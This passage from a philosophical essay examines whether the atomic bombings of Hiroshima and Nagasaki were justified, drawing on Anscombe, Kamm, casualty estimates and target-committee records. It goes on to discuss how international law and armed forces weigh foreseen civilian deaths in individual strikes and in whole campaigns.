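In *Hiroshima and ethics*, the British journalist Oliver Kamm also counts the people under Japanese rule, arguing that they were dying in their hundreds of thousands every month. If even 100,000 a month were dying, ending the war three months sooner would have saved 300,000 people, more than the bombs killed on the highest of the usual estimates. This is the hardest part of the defence of the bombing to rebut, because it does not depend on an invasion. The New York Review of Books noted that even Herbert Feis, a historian who defended the bombing, accepted that Japan would have surrendered before the end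 of 1945, and probably before November, without the bomb or a landing. If that judgment, made in hindsight, is right, nobody would have died in an invasion of Kyushu, but people in China and Southeast Asia would still have died before the surrender.

Peter Kuznick, another historian, says that these Asian deaths played little if any part in the wartime calculations of Truman and his advisers. That need not matter to a consequentialist, since the lives count whether or not anyone was thinking of them. Stimson wrote that his chief purpose was to win with as few deaths as possible among the men in his own armies, and American Heritage's *The Biggest Decision* similarly defends Truman by appealing to his duty to the men under his command. Commanders do owe their soldiers special care, but a duty of this kind normally determines whom to rescue first, not whom one may kill. A mother, for example,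 may save her own child before a stranger's, but she may not kill the stranger's child to do it.

### What officials expected an invasion to cost

The estimates that officials had in 1945 varied widely, and people who quote them often confuse deaths with casualties, which include the wounded and missing.

On June 18 President Truman met his military chiefs to ask what losses to expect from an invasion. McFarland (1945), in *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House*, recorded that the chiefs thought it wrong to give any estimate in numbers. But they said that casualties in the first thirty days on Kyushu should not exceed those in the campaign on Luzon, in the Philippines, where there had been 31,000 American casualties. Admiral Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, objected that the troops on Okinawa had lost 35 percent, and asked how many would go to Kyushu. General Marshall, the head of the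 Army, answered 766,700.

Nobody at the meeting is on record as doing the multiplication, which gives about 268,000. Friar Musings' *An Olympic Decision* (2025) puts that at two and a half times the figures of the planners and of General MacArthur, who was to command the landing. But the result depends on which troops one counts. Leahy wrote in his diary that Marshall expected to lose no more than 63,000 of 190,000 combat troops. Since 35 percent of 190,000 is 66,500, Leahy and Marshall may have disagreed less than it seems.

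Some estimates were much higher. D. M. Giangreco, in History News Network's *President Truman and the Atom Bomb Decision*, showed that Truman had received a memorandum from former President Herbert Hoover warning that an invasion could kill 500,000 to 1,000,000 Americans. Truman sent it to Stimson and others for comment. Army staff officers replied that a million dead was "entirely too high under the present plan of campaign" and double their own estimates. Historians still dispute how much anyone relied on such figures, and Bernstein (1986), in *A Post-War Myth*, called the claim of 500,000 American lives saved a myth.

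The number of people the bombs killed is uncertain too. *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Wellerstein, 2020) finds that most authors use one of two sets of figures. American officials in the 1940s estimated about 70,000 deaths at Hiroshima and 40,000 at Nagasaki. In the 1970s, Japanese and foreign scientists estimated about 140,000 and 70,000. Their figures included people the earlier counts had missed, such as commuters and Korean forced laborers.

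| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs, June 1945 | up to 31,000 | American casualties in the first thirty days on Kyushu |
| Leahy's percentage applied to all assault troops | about 268,000 | American casualties on Kyushu |
| Hoover's memorandum, 1945 | 500,000 to 1,000,000 | American deaths in the whole invasion |
| Stimson, 1947 | over 1,000,000 | American casualties in the whole invasion |
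| American estimates of the 1940s | about 110,000 | Deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Scientists' estimate of the 1970s | about 210,000 | Deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

If one casualty in four dies, Leahy's percentage implies at most about 67,000 American deaths on Kyushu, fewer than the bombs killed on either estimate. So a defender of the bombing who counts only American lives has to include the later invasion of Honshu or accept something like Hoover's numbers. The argument is much stronger if it also counts Japanese lives. The Americans expected to face about 350,000 Japanese troops on Kyushu, and on Luzon the Japanese had lost five men, killed or captured, for every American casualty.

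Whether the bombs saved enough lives to justify their use depends on how much worse it is to kill than to let die. A moderate deontologist who counted each intentional killing as heavily as two deaths would require the bombs to have saved 220,000 people on the lower toll and 420,000 on the higher, and defenders can plausibly claim that many. If he counted each killing as heavily as 30 deaths, he would require 3.3 or 6.3 million, which is hard to reach unless most of the Japanese army would have fought to the death. The choice of weight affects the answer more than the choice of toll. Wellerstein similarly advises people to rethink any argument that depends on one particular toll being correct.

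### Anscombe's charge of murder

In 1956 Oxford University offered Truman an honorary degree. Elizabeth Anscombe, then a tutor at one of its colleges, spoke against it and lost. According to Oxford University Press' *G.E.M. Anscombe on the evil of demanding unconditional surrender in war*, only three or four colleagues joined her. She then published her reasons in a pamphlet.

Anscombe's central claim in *Mr. Truman's Degree* (1956) is that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. She insisted that every term in this formula was necessary. Someone who attacks many munitions factories and dockyards as carefully as possible can know "as a matter of statistical certainty" that he will kill some innocent people, but she did not count this as murder. She also held that the ban does not depend on a treaty or on what the enemy does, unlike the rules of boxing, which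 a fighter might abandon if his opponent did.

She qualified this by saying that such killing becomes murder when the attacker is unscrupulous in considering the possibilities. Her example came from a Dutch correspondent, who wrote that the British had bombed the sea dykes of Zeeland and drowned hundreds of people, although the Dutch were their allies. Anscombe took the purpose to be trapping fleeing German soldiers, and thought her correspondent had a point. Sometimes, she argued, an attacker can reach his target only by attacking something that includes large numbers of innocent people. If he does so, he cannot very well say that they died by accident, and his action is murder.

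The flooded farmers are a difficult case for the doctrine of double effect. Their drowning did nothing to trap the Germans, and the plan would have worked equally well if they had all escaped by boat, so by the usual test their deaths were a side effect. Anscombe's idea of murder is therefore wider than a ban on killing as a means. *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (Stuchlik 2024) uses her unpublished papers to explain how the two parts of this idea fit together. Intentionally killing the innocent is the "hard core" of murder, and no good result can clear the killer. Around it lies a blurred area of killings that the agent foresees but does not intend, where a great enough good can clear him. In her example, a man driving a live bomb out of town shakes a policeman off his car, and the policeman dies in the traffic, but nobody would call the driver a murderer.

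Anscombe defined the innocent as all those who are neither fighting nor supplying the fighters with the means of fighting. In this sense the word means "not harming", regardless of guilt. A conscript who hates the war may be attacked even while he sleeps in camp, but he becomes innocent once he surrenders. A farmer whose wheat feeds the army is innocent throughout. She admitted that the line is hard to draw in places but thought it absurd to conclude that no line exists. On her definition, a worker in a Hiroshima arms factory was probably not innocent, but the city's schoolchildren were. Wellerstein reports that about 98 percent of the schoolchildren roughly a kilometer from the explosion died.

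Critics had asked Anscombe whether she would boil one baby to spare a thousand people some frightful disaster, or a million if a thousand was too few. She treated the question as a symptom of what had gone wrong. Her absolutist answer won't persuade anyone who thinks the ban on killing gives way at some point, but such a person can still agree with her that the bombing was murder. As Stuchlik explains, Anscombe denied that "murder" simply means wrongful killing, since otherwise nobody could argue that an act was wrong because it was murder. Her use of the word therefore leaves open whether a murder could ever be justified. The Week's *How to justify the war crime in Hiroshima* takes nearly this position, holding that the bombings were war crimes and that Truman was still probably right to order them.

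### "Given the conditions"

Anscombe conceded that, "given the conditions," the bombs had pretty certainly saved a huge number of lives. She accepted that without them the Allies would have invaded, very many soldiers on both sides would have died, ordinary bombing would have killed large numbers of civilians, and the Japanese might well have massacred their prisoners.

She replied that the Allies had created those conditions by demanding unconditional surrender, which she called "the root of all evil". A country that fights for a definite aim, such as the return of stolen territory, can stop when it achieves that aim. If it demands that the enemy submit to whatever it decides, the enemy has reason to fight to the end, and the most ferocious methods then seem necessary. She also believed that Truman knew Japan had twice tried to open peace negotiations.

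Some of the officials involved had the same worry. At the June meeting, Leahy feared that insisting on unconditional surrender would only make the Japanese desperate and increase American casualties. Truman answered that he did not feel he could change public opinion on the matter. In July, Stimson advised him that the Japanese would be more likely to accept a warning that left room for their Emperor's dynasty, but the Potsdam Declaration, the Allies' ultimatum of July 26, did not mention the Emperor. Japan's surrender offer two weeks later included a reservation about his sovereignty, and the Allied reply implicitly recognized his position. Nuclear Secrecy's *Hiroshima at 67* suggests that the Allies could probably have achieved their main goals far earlier if they had offered at the start the terms they eventually accepted.

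Kamm disputes this history. He says that Japan's government never offered peace, that some members of its elite only hoped for a bargain that would let Japan keep its empire and autocracy, and that the Potsdam terms were explicit. Even after both bombs, Japan's leading council could not agree to surrender. Stimson also wrote that the Japanese proposals involved keeping important conquered areas.

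Kamm's evidence is a good reason to doubt that peace was easy to obtain, but not that it was worth offering to let Japan keep the Emperor before destroying a city. If Japan had refused, the bombs would still have been available. The best objection is that a concession might have encouraged the Japanese generals to hold out for more, though nobody can now say how likely that was. Cordell Hull, the former Secretary of State, called Hoover's more lenient terms "appeasement". *Four Days in May* notes that Stimson and other defenders of the bombing insisted after the war that they had faced a stark choice between the invasion and the bomb. A calculation of lives saved is only as good as its account of what would have happened without the bomb, and the people who made this calculation had some control over that.

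The same reasoning applies to the fire raids. A man who has killed one person has a poor excuse if he says he would otherwise have killed two. If burning Tokyo was murder, then the United States could have prevented the deaths in future raids by not carrying them out. Defenders of the atomic bombing can fairly count as saved the people whom Japanese forces would have killed, but it is harder to see why the United States should get credit for sparing people it would otherwise have killed.

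If Kamm is right about the history, Anscombe's reply to the claim that the bombs were necessary fails. She could still call the bombing murder, because she holds that it is wrong to kill the innocent as a means even when nothing else will work.

### Were the civilian deaths a means?

Truman announced that the first bomb had fallen on "a military base". Hiroshima did contain an army headquarters and a port from which troops embarked. If the bomb was aimed at these, the civilian deaths might have been a side effect, like the deaths of the people beside the tactical bomber's factory.

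The records of how officials chose the target make this hard to believe. Malloy traces the choice of cities to Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. Some scientists wanted to demonstrate the bomb in a desert. In 1944 William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of turning it into a usable weapon, objected that observers would be disappointed because a desert would contain "no humans and only sample structures".

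The Target Committee (1945), a group of scientists and officers, agreed in May that the psychological effect on Japan was very important. Its members liked Hiroshima because the bomb could destroy a large part of a city that size, and because the nearby hills would probably focus the blast. They preferred Kyoto because they thought its educated people would better appreciate the weapon's significance. They agreed that any small military target should lie within a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the bomb missed. At their last meeting they decided to ignore the industrial areas, which were small and mostly on the edges of the cities, and to aim the first bomb at the city center.

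On May 29, General Marshall suggested using the bomb first on a purely military target, such as a large naval installation, and then, if necessary, on manufacturing areas after warning people to leave. Two days later Stimson told the Interim Committee, which advised the President on atomic policy, that they could not concentrate on a civilian area but should make a profound psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. The chemist James Conant proposed a compromise target, a vital war plant with many workers and their houses close around it, and Stimson agreed. The airmen then chose their own aiming point in the middle of Hiroshima. Malloy found no evidence that General Groves, who ran the bomb project, ever told Stimson that the airmen would not be aiming at a war plant.

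The bombing was direct agency in Quinn's sense even if nobody needed the civilians to die, because the planners wanted the explosion to hit a community, and the people were part of what made it impressive. Anscombe's formula covers it too, since the object of the attack was a city full of innocent people. The argument that nobody needed them to die is the same excuse that Bennett constructed for the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead. It has some support. Stimson wanted to prove that the United States could destroy Japan, and an empty city in ruins might have proved it. Malloy also thinks the planners chose cities chiefly to get the most out of the blast, which did little damage to solid military structures, and only later justified the choice by the shock it would cause. But if the planners had wanted only the ruins, they could have tried the warning Marshall proposed.

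Scanlon judges a raid with two aims by its military target alone, and this test leads to the same result. Destroying an army headquarters and a port could not have justified killing 70,000 people, let alone 140,000, when Japan's navy had almost ceased to exist and its ports were already under blockade. The large number of lives the bombing was expected to save depended entirely on surrender, which the shock was supposed to bring about. A defender who cites those lives is therefore relying on the part of the plan that used the city as a means.

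Truman's intention is less clear. On July 25 he wrote in his diary that he had told Stimson to use the bomb on soldiers and sailors, "not women and children", and that the target would be purely military. In *A “purely military” target* (2018), Wellerstein argues that Truman may not have understood that Hiroshima was a city with a base in it. Wellerstein also denies that Truman ever weighed the bomb against an invasion, according to *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society. After Nagasaki, Truman took back control of the bombs, telling his cabinet that he did not like killing "all those kids".

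If Truman really thought he was bombing a military base, he did not choose to kill the innocent as a means, and Anscombe's charge fits the planners better than it fits him. But Stuchlik reports that she counted ignorance as voluntary when a person could and should have found out the truth but was too careless to do so. Truman could have asked how many people lived in Hiroshima. Malloy thinks that Truman, like Stimson, was deceiving himself, helped by target reports that stressed the cities' military importance.

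### Kamm's criticism and the reply

Kamm reads Anscombe as holding that killing the innocent is always murder. He replies that intentionally killing them is usually but not always wrong. His example, from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, is a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water, which Germany needed for its atomic bomb project. Saboteurs sank it, killing 26 of the 53 people on board, and Kamm thinks they were right to.

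Bertram (2007), in *Kamm versus Anscombe*, answers that Kamm has left out the words "as a means to their ends". The saboteurs wanted the heavy water at the bottom of the lake, and would have been glad if every passenger had swum ashore. Anscombe would therefore probably have allowed the sinking, as long as the saboteurs had been scrupulous about the passengers. At Hiroshima, Bertram argues, the Americans killed a very large number of people to persuade the Japanese government to make a political decision. He asks Kamm to imagine pursuing a disastrous policy that somebody could make him abandon by killing a series of innocent people. Those killings would plainly be murder, despite their good results.

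One of Bertram's readers objected that the comparison leaves out Japan's aggression and the deaths it was already causing. Bertram replied that the victims were still innocent, whatever other Japanese people had done. Another reader asked how Hiroshima differed from dropping the bomb on a large army in Manchuria purely as a demonstration, since that would also be killing some people to persuade others. By Anscombe's definition, soldiers under arms are "harming" and so are legitimate targets. Hiroshima was wrong because the people killed as a demonstration there were not harming anyone.

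Bertram is right about the misquotation, but that does not answer Kamm's other argument, that ending the war was a supreme emergency for the peoples whom Japan had conquered. Coady's objection that Walzer's exception favors states supports her argument. If hundreds of thousands of captives really were dying each month, this is a better reason for the bombing than any estimate of American casualties. The bombing would still have to meet Walzer's condition that no other effective means was available. The Allies had not yet tried giving Japan an assurance about the Emperor. Marshall had also said at the June meeting that a Soviet attack might finally make Japan surrender, and the Soviet Union did not declare war until August 8, two days after the bombing.

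Dumitrescu (2019), in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*, accepts Anscombe's verdict on Hiroshima but objects to her tolerance of other raids. He argues that a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, certain that he will kill civilians nearby, also uses them as a means. If so, anyone who condemns Truman must either condemn all modern war or admit that it is sometimes permissible to kill innocent people intentionally. But certainty alone does not turn a side effect into a means, and the pilot could welcome a warning that emptied the streets around the factory. Under Anscombe's qualification about unscrupulousness, though, she would call him a murderer too if he could have given that warning and didn't bother, even though he never aimed at anybody.

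## How should foreseen civilian deaths be weighed in a military attack?

Anscombe would not have condemned a pilot for bombing a munitions factory if he was scrupulous about the people living nearby. She did not say how many of their deaths would be justified. Governments tried to write a rule for this in 1977, and armies say they now apply it before each planned strike.

### What the law forbids and requires

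The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Additional Protocol I of 1977*. Article 51 forbids making civilians "the object of attack" and forbids violence whose main purpose is to terrorize them. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An attack on a military target may still kill civilians, but it is unlawful if the incidental harm the attacker should expect them to suffer is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

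Article 57 lists what an attacker must do before and during an attack. Nearly the same duties appear in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

| Duty | Protocol I | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never aim an attack at civilians or use violence mainly to terrorize them | 51(2) | 1 and 2 |
| Do everything feasible to check that the target is military | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
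| Choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimize it | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 and 18 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that it would break these rules | 57(2)(b) | 19 |
| Give effective advance warning, unless circumstances do not permit it | 57(2)(c) | 20 |
| Among targets of similar military value, attack the one that endangers civilians least | 57(3) | 21 |

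The customary rules matter because neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Protocol. In *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) word the ban on excessive harm almost exactly as the Protocol does, and find that the ban applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, sets a higher bar for convicting anyone. A commander commits this war crime only if he launches an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm, whereas the Protocol also covers harm that he should have expected. The harm must also be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage he anticipates, and the Statute makes this a crime only in international conflicts. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, warns against reading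 these limits into the Protocol. An attack can therefore be unlawful even if nobody could go to prison for it.

### How closely the law follows double effect

The ban on aiming at civilians corresponds to the doctrine's ban on causing a death as a means, and the ban on excessive harm corresponds to its proportionality condition. The law also has something like Scanlon's test for raids with two aims. Gillard explains that only a military advantage counts, and that lowering civilian morale is not one. Under this rule, a modern defender of the Hiroshima bombing could not weigh a surrender brought about by shock against the civilian deaths.

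In other respects the law is stricter than the doctrine's four conditions. Suppose destroying a factory is important enough to justify fifty deaths, and a daytime raid would kill five. The raid passes all four conditions, but it is still unlawful if the attacker could feasibly have attacked at night and killed nobody. The attacker must also warn the residents where he can. Catholic moralists already asked for care of this kind, but the Protocol turns it into several specific duties, each of which an attacker can breach separately.

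The Protocol also requires a soldier who is unsure whether someone is a fighter or a civilian to treat that person as a civilian. The treaty does not say how much doubt is enough to trigger this rule. If any doubt were enough, the rule would seem to be the strictest answer to the absolutist's problem about uncertainty, but soldiers could hardly fight under it.

The doctrine of double effect requires a good end, while the law requires only a military advantage, which an invader can gain by bombing a defender's bridge. Tadros (2018), in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, argues that almost all killing by the unjust side in a war is wrong, since that side has little of value to set against the deaths. If so, the law permits many killings that no version of double effect could justify. The usual defense of the law is that both sides believe their cause is just, so a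 rule that only the just side could invoke would restrain nobody. This is a good reason for the law to treat both sides alike, but a lawful strike may still be a serious wrong.

The law counts only some foreseen civilian deaths. Indirect harm can count, although the military advantage must be direct. If bombing a power station will stop the water pumps and cause deaths from disease, Gillard holds that those deaths count. But if the enemy will execute villagers in revenge for the attack, their deaths do not count, because they do not result from the attack's physical effects. A consequentialist would count both, and a commander who knew that the executions would follow could hardly ignore them in good conscience.

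Lawyers also disagree about what makes harm "incidental". Suppose a bomb will kill one fighter and a hundred civilians. According to the Lieber Institute's *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of “Incidental” Civilian Harm* (2025), some scholars now argue that civilian harm is incidental only if it is a mere side-consequence of the attack, a view the post calls the "Lesser Effects Thesis". On this view, the bombing might be unlawful without any weighing. Opponents reply that harm of any size is incidental if it is an undesired result of attacking a military target. Their reading is closer to double effect, which classifies a death by the attacker's aim. Under it, the hundred civilians are protected only by the rule that incidental harm must not be "excessive".

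### Should soldiers take risks to spare civilians?

Walzer thought the proportionality condition gave civilians too little protection, since almost any military gain can seem to outweigh some deaths. He also thought that not wanting civilians to die was too easy a standard, so he asked attackers to intend to reduce the harm to them as far as possible, even at extra risk to themselves. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he discussed the Allied attacks on Vemork, the Norwegian plant that made Germany's heavy water. The Allies first sent commandos because bombing would have endangered Norwegian civilians, and more than thirty men died in the first attempt. A second team blew up the equipment without killing anyone. When the Germans repaired the plant, American bombers attacked it and killed about twenty civilians.

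Walzer thought soldiers should accept added risk up to roughly the point where more would doom the operation or make losses too heavy for it to be repeated. This limit is vague, but it still rules out never accepting any additional risk.

Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, rejected this ranking in 2005. They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that his state owes him more than it owes foreign civilians in territory it does not control. They concluded that the state should put his safety ahead of those civilians' safety when it fights terrorists who operate among them. Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit replied in 2009 with imaginary cases in which Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, seizes an Israeli kibbutz and holds Israeli citizens there in one case and Lebanese villagers in another. They argued that the army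 should take the same risks to avoid killing the villagers as it would to avoid killing the Israelis.

The reply is persuasive about killing, though less so about rescue. A state may send food to its own citizens before it sends any to foreigners, but it may not make its citizens safer by moving danger onto foreigners who have done nothing to lose their rights. Kasher and Yadlin's strongest point is that a conscript fighting a just war has not lost his rights either. If so, his life should count as much as a civilian's, and an army need not lose ten soldiers to save two civilians. Walzer's principle does not set a limit for a commander between that case and its reverse, in which losing two soldiers would save ten civilians.

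The law does not settle how far a commander must expose his own forces to danger to limit civilian deaths. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed this among the unresolved questions about proportionality. For part of the campaign, NATO's pilots flew above 15,000 feet, out of reach of most air defenses, where they might not be able to verify a target by eye. The committee found nothing inherently unlawful in this, and thought modern sensors had let the pilots distinguish military from civilian targets in the vast majority of cases.

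One case shows how bombing from a great height could endanger civilians. A crew many miles away fired a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge, and a passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train too. At least ten people died. The committee agreed that nobody had targeted the train, so the deaths were a side effect of the attack, but it was divided over whether firing the second bomb was reckless.

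### How armed forces estimate deaths and limit them

Before a planned strike, analysts estimate how many civilians it will kill. In simplified form, they multiply the area in which the weapon is deadly by the number of people likely to be there per square meter at that hour, and by the share of them who would probably die. If a bomb affects 2,000 square meters of housing with five people per 1,000 square meters at night, and half of those affected would die, the estimate is five deaths. Its accuracy is limited by the figure for how many people are at home, which is often the hardest thing to know.

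Many forces set a limit on expected civilian deaths above which a more senior person has to approve the strike. The *New York Times* reported in 2003 that American commanders in Iraq needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than fifty such strikes, and he approved them all. In 2016 *USA Today* reported that, in some areas, American forces fighting the Islamic State could carry out strikes that put ten civilians at risk. Some limits have been much lower. Gillard cites NATO's "zero civilian casualty allowance" for Libya in 2011, and a 2010 directive in Afghanistan that required commanders to establish that no civilians were present before approving a strike.

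Israel sharply raised its limits on how many civilians a strike could endanger after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. According to a *New York Times* investigation published in December 2024, Israeli officers in earlier Gaza wars often had to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians, and could sometimes risk five. An order issued on the day of the attack let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 in each strike, even against low-ranking fighters. Senior commanders approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 people. The investigation also found that officers often estimated how many people were in a building from mobile phone use across the wider neighborhood. The army later tightened some of the rules. It acknowledged that they had changed after October 7 but said its forces had followed the law.

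The United States loosened its controls on military attacks in 2025. In February CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had eased the limits on air strikes and commando raids outside conventional war zones and given commanders more freedom to choose targets. Within weeks newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close the offices it had set up to reduce civilian harm. In September Hegseth told generals that there would be no more "overbearing rules of engagement".

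These limits are policy and do not show what the law allows. A force with a limit of zero may be stricter than the law, for political reasons or to win over the local population, so Gillard sets such practice aside when she asks how states interpret the rule. A high limit does not show what is lawful either. An officer with authority to risk 20 civilians still has to decide whether attacking this particular fighter justifies that risk, and he fails to do so if he treats the limit as automatic permission.

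### Does it matter how likely the victim was to be innocent?

A civilian who supplies an army with shells may contribute more to a war than a frightened conscript who never fires. Parry (2020), in *Seth Lazar, Sparing Civilians*, explains why this is a problem for philosophers who justify killing soldiers by saying that they are liable to be killed. If a small responsibility for an unjust war is enough to make someone liable, then many civilians are liable too, but if liability requires a large responsibility, many soldiers are not liable.

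Seth Lazar's *Sparing Civilians* (2015) accepts that most people killed in war, soldiers included, are not liable to be killed. It defends the special protection of civilians by arguing that, with rare exceptions, killing them is a worse wrong than killing soldiers. Lazar argues that killing civilians is more often pointless and more often uses the victims instead of removing a threat they pose, and that civilians are usually less able to defend themselves. His most original argument, about risk, is that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, from the killer's point of view, that the victim was not liable, and civilians are less likely to be liable than soldiers.

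In one of Lazar's examples, Allie, a demolition worker, hears that a sniper is shooting people in a nearby square and blows up a building to kill a man on the roof. He turns out to be Bruce, who was holding a camera. In one version, the radio has named the building and Allie has checked through a telescope, so she is 99 percent sure he is the sniper. In the other, she can barely see him and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he is the sniper. Bruce is innocent and dies in both versions, but Lazar thinks Allie wrongs him more in the second.

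Part of his reason is that such risks are disrespectful, and another part is security. People are secure when they do not depend on luck to escape wrongful harm. Someone willing to kill on a 20 percent suspicion would kill in many more situations than someone who waits until she is almost sure. The first killer therefore leaves Bruce's survival more to chance, and Bruce can object to this as well as to his death.

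Tadros agrees that it matters how likely the victim is to be innocent, since the chance that a man is an attacker is part of the justification for killing him. But he distinguishes this from how likely the victim is to die. If a man speeds home to watch football and kills a pedestrian, how badly he has acted depends on how dangerous his driving was, because he can point out that he might well have hurt nobody. A sniper who is trying to kill an innocent person can't use the same excuse. He was doing his best to prevent her survival, so being a poor shot doesn't make the murder any less serious.

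Lazar replies with the example of a man who points a revolver with 1,000 chambers at somebody and pulls the trigger. He thinks that if the victim dies, the killer wronged him more if he loaded 999 bullets than if he loaded one. This may be true of a killer who is playing a game and might be content with either result, but it is harder to believe of one who wants his victim dead and has only one bullet. Tadros's account explains the difference, and Tadros allows a similar exception for a man who is forced to try to kill and hopes to fail.

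Lazar and Tadros agree that probability matters for foreseen deaths, which supports the ordinary practice of weighing a probable death more heavily than an unlikely one. They disagree about attacks that spread the danger among many people. Tadros objects that bombing a large city at random gives each resident only a small risk, while attacking a few soldiers gives each of them a high one, so Lazar's concern for people who face high risks could favor bombing the city. Lazar's later work suggests an answer, although he calls the question tricky. If Allie knows that one of ten people is probably in the building, he thinks she wrongs Bruce as much as if only Bruce could be there, because what matters is the chance of killing some innocent person rather than Bruce in particular. On that view, a bomb sure to kill one of a thousand residents is as bad as one sure to kill a known resident.

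Parry doubts that the killer's evidence can matter so much, and offers a rescue case as a test. Two gunmen are each about to shoot a different innocent person, whom they suspect of being a murderer. On one gunman's evidence, his suspicion is 80 percent likely to be right; on the other's, only 20 percent. A bystander who knows that both victims are innocent can save just one. On Lazar's view, she has more reason to save the victim of the gunman with weaker evidence, since that killing would be the worse violation, but it seems fairer to toss a coin. Lazar could reply that the probabilities give reasons only to the killers. His view would then still guide a commander choosing between targets, but outsiders, including those who make the laws of war, would have less reason to prefer that he spare the civilians.

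### A thousand strikes

Suppose an air force plans 1,000 strikes on supply trucks, and each has a 2 percent chance of killing one civilian. The number of expected deaths is

1,000 × 0.02 = 20

Suppose an army launches a thousand strikes, each with a 2 percent chance of killing one civilian. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about one in 600 million, and the toll will very probably be between ten and thirty. Yet an officer who reviews a single strike and rounds its expected deaths to the nearest whole number will record zero. If officers honestly did this for every strike, the deaths would never be weighed against the military advantage. A prosecutor would also have difficulty using the Rome Statute, since nobody who launched a single strike knew that it would kill anyone.

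In NATO's 1999 campaign, too, most strikes killed no civilians and a few killed many. The ICTY committee reported 10,484 strike sorties and about 500 civilian deaths, or roughly one death for every 21 sorties. Human Rights Watch traced the deaths to ninety incidents, and twelve of these caused more than 60 percent of the deaths.

An army can correct the rounding mistake by recording 0.02 instead of zero. Deciding what the reviewers should weigh is harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that destroying a truck the enemy needs justifies at most 0.05 expected deaths.

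| Campaign of 1,000 strikes | Each strike reviewed alone | Campaign reviewed as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Every truck matters, and each strike risks 0.02 deaths | All pass | Passes: 20 deaths against a maximum of 50 |
| The same, but only the first 200 trucks matter because the enemy then changes to trains | All pass if reviewers assume every truck matters | Fails: 20 deaths against a maximum of 10 |
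| 999 strikes risk nobody, and one is sure to kill 20 people for one truck | One fails | Passes: 20 deaths against a maximum of 50 |

In the first campaign the size of the operation makes no difference, because the benefits grow as fast as the deaths. The other two show why both kinds of review are needed. Reviewing only individual strikes misses a campaign that has stopped achieving anything, and reviewing only the total lets harmless strikes offset a terrible one. JUSTICE, a legal magazine, quotes the observation that attacking states usually prefer to assess the campaign as a whole for this reason.

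The law mostly assesses individual attacks. States have insisted that an attack's advantage means the advantage of the attack "considered as a whole", and Gillard explains that several strikes should be assessed together when the value of one depends on the others. If an air force must destroy every anti-aircraft battery in an area before any of the raids is useful, it should weigh the combined advantage of the raids against all their expected civilian victims. Gillard adds that an attacker must count advantage and civilian deaths over the same set of strikes, so it may not claim the advantage of the whole operation while counting only the civilians killed by one bomb.

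Lawyers disagree about whether many lawful attacks can add up to an unlawful campaign. In its *Kupreškić* judgment of January 2000, a trial chamber of the ICTY suggested that repeated attacks in the gray area between legal and illegal might be unlawful cumulatively. The committee on the NATO bombing replied that merely adding up lawful attacks cannot produce a crime. It read the judgment as calling for an overall assessment of civilian deaths against the goals of the campaign. Gillard finds little support for the tribunal's suggestion and thinks it counter-intuitive that individually lawful attacks could be unlawful together.

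This is less odd than it sounds, because Huemer's principle that two right acts cannot combine into a wrong one applies only when neither act changes the effects of the other. In the second campaign the early strikes do change the effects of the later ones. They drive the enemy onto the railway, so the later strikes achieve nothing. Each later strike was therefore disproportionate, but only someone looking at the whole campaign could have noticed.

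The law on going to war also requires force in self-defense to be proportionate, but the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* notes that this test ignores incidental harm to civilians, except when a state compares its options for defending itself. Lubell and Cohen (2020) add in *Strategic Proportionality* that lawyers often apply the test only to the opening of a war, and that it may not apply to civil wars at all. They propose a new rule that would require governments to keep weighing the total harm against their strategic aims for as long as the fighting lasts, but they do not claim that it is already binding.

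*Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (Bohrer and Osiel, 2013) describes a case that such a rule would cover. A state has put up with years of skirmishes and roadside bombs on its border. After one especially deadly bomb, it launches a large campaign to deter its enemy, attacking only military targets. Every strike may be lawful, yet the campaign may kill far more civilians than the skirmishes would ever have harmed. Deterrence is not a concrete and direct advantage of any one strike, so nobody reviewing the strikes has to ask whether deterrence justifies the total number of civilian deaths.

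Israel briefly had such a limit. According to the *New York Times* investigation, an order of October 8, 2023 allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and the army dropped this cap two days later. A cap on the total can prevent many small permissions from adding up unnoticed, whereas a limit of 20 civilians per strike alone would let officers endanger 20,000 people in 1,000 strikes without asking anyone more senior. But 500 may be far too many on a day when the strikes achieve little, a problem that any fixed limit shares.

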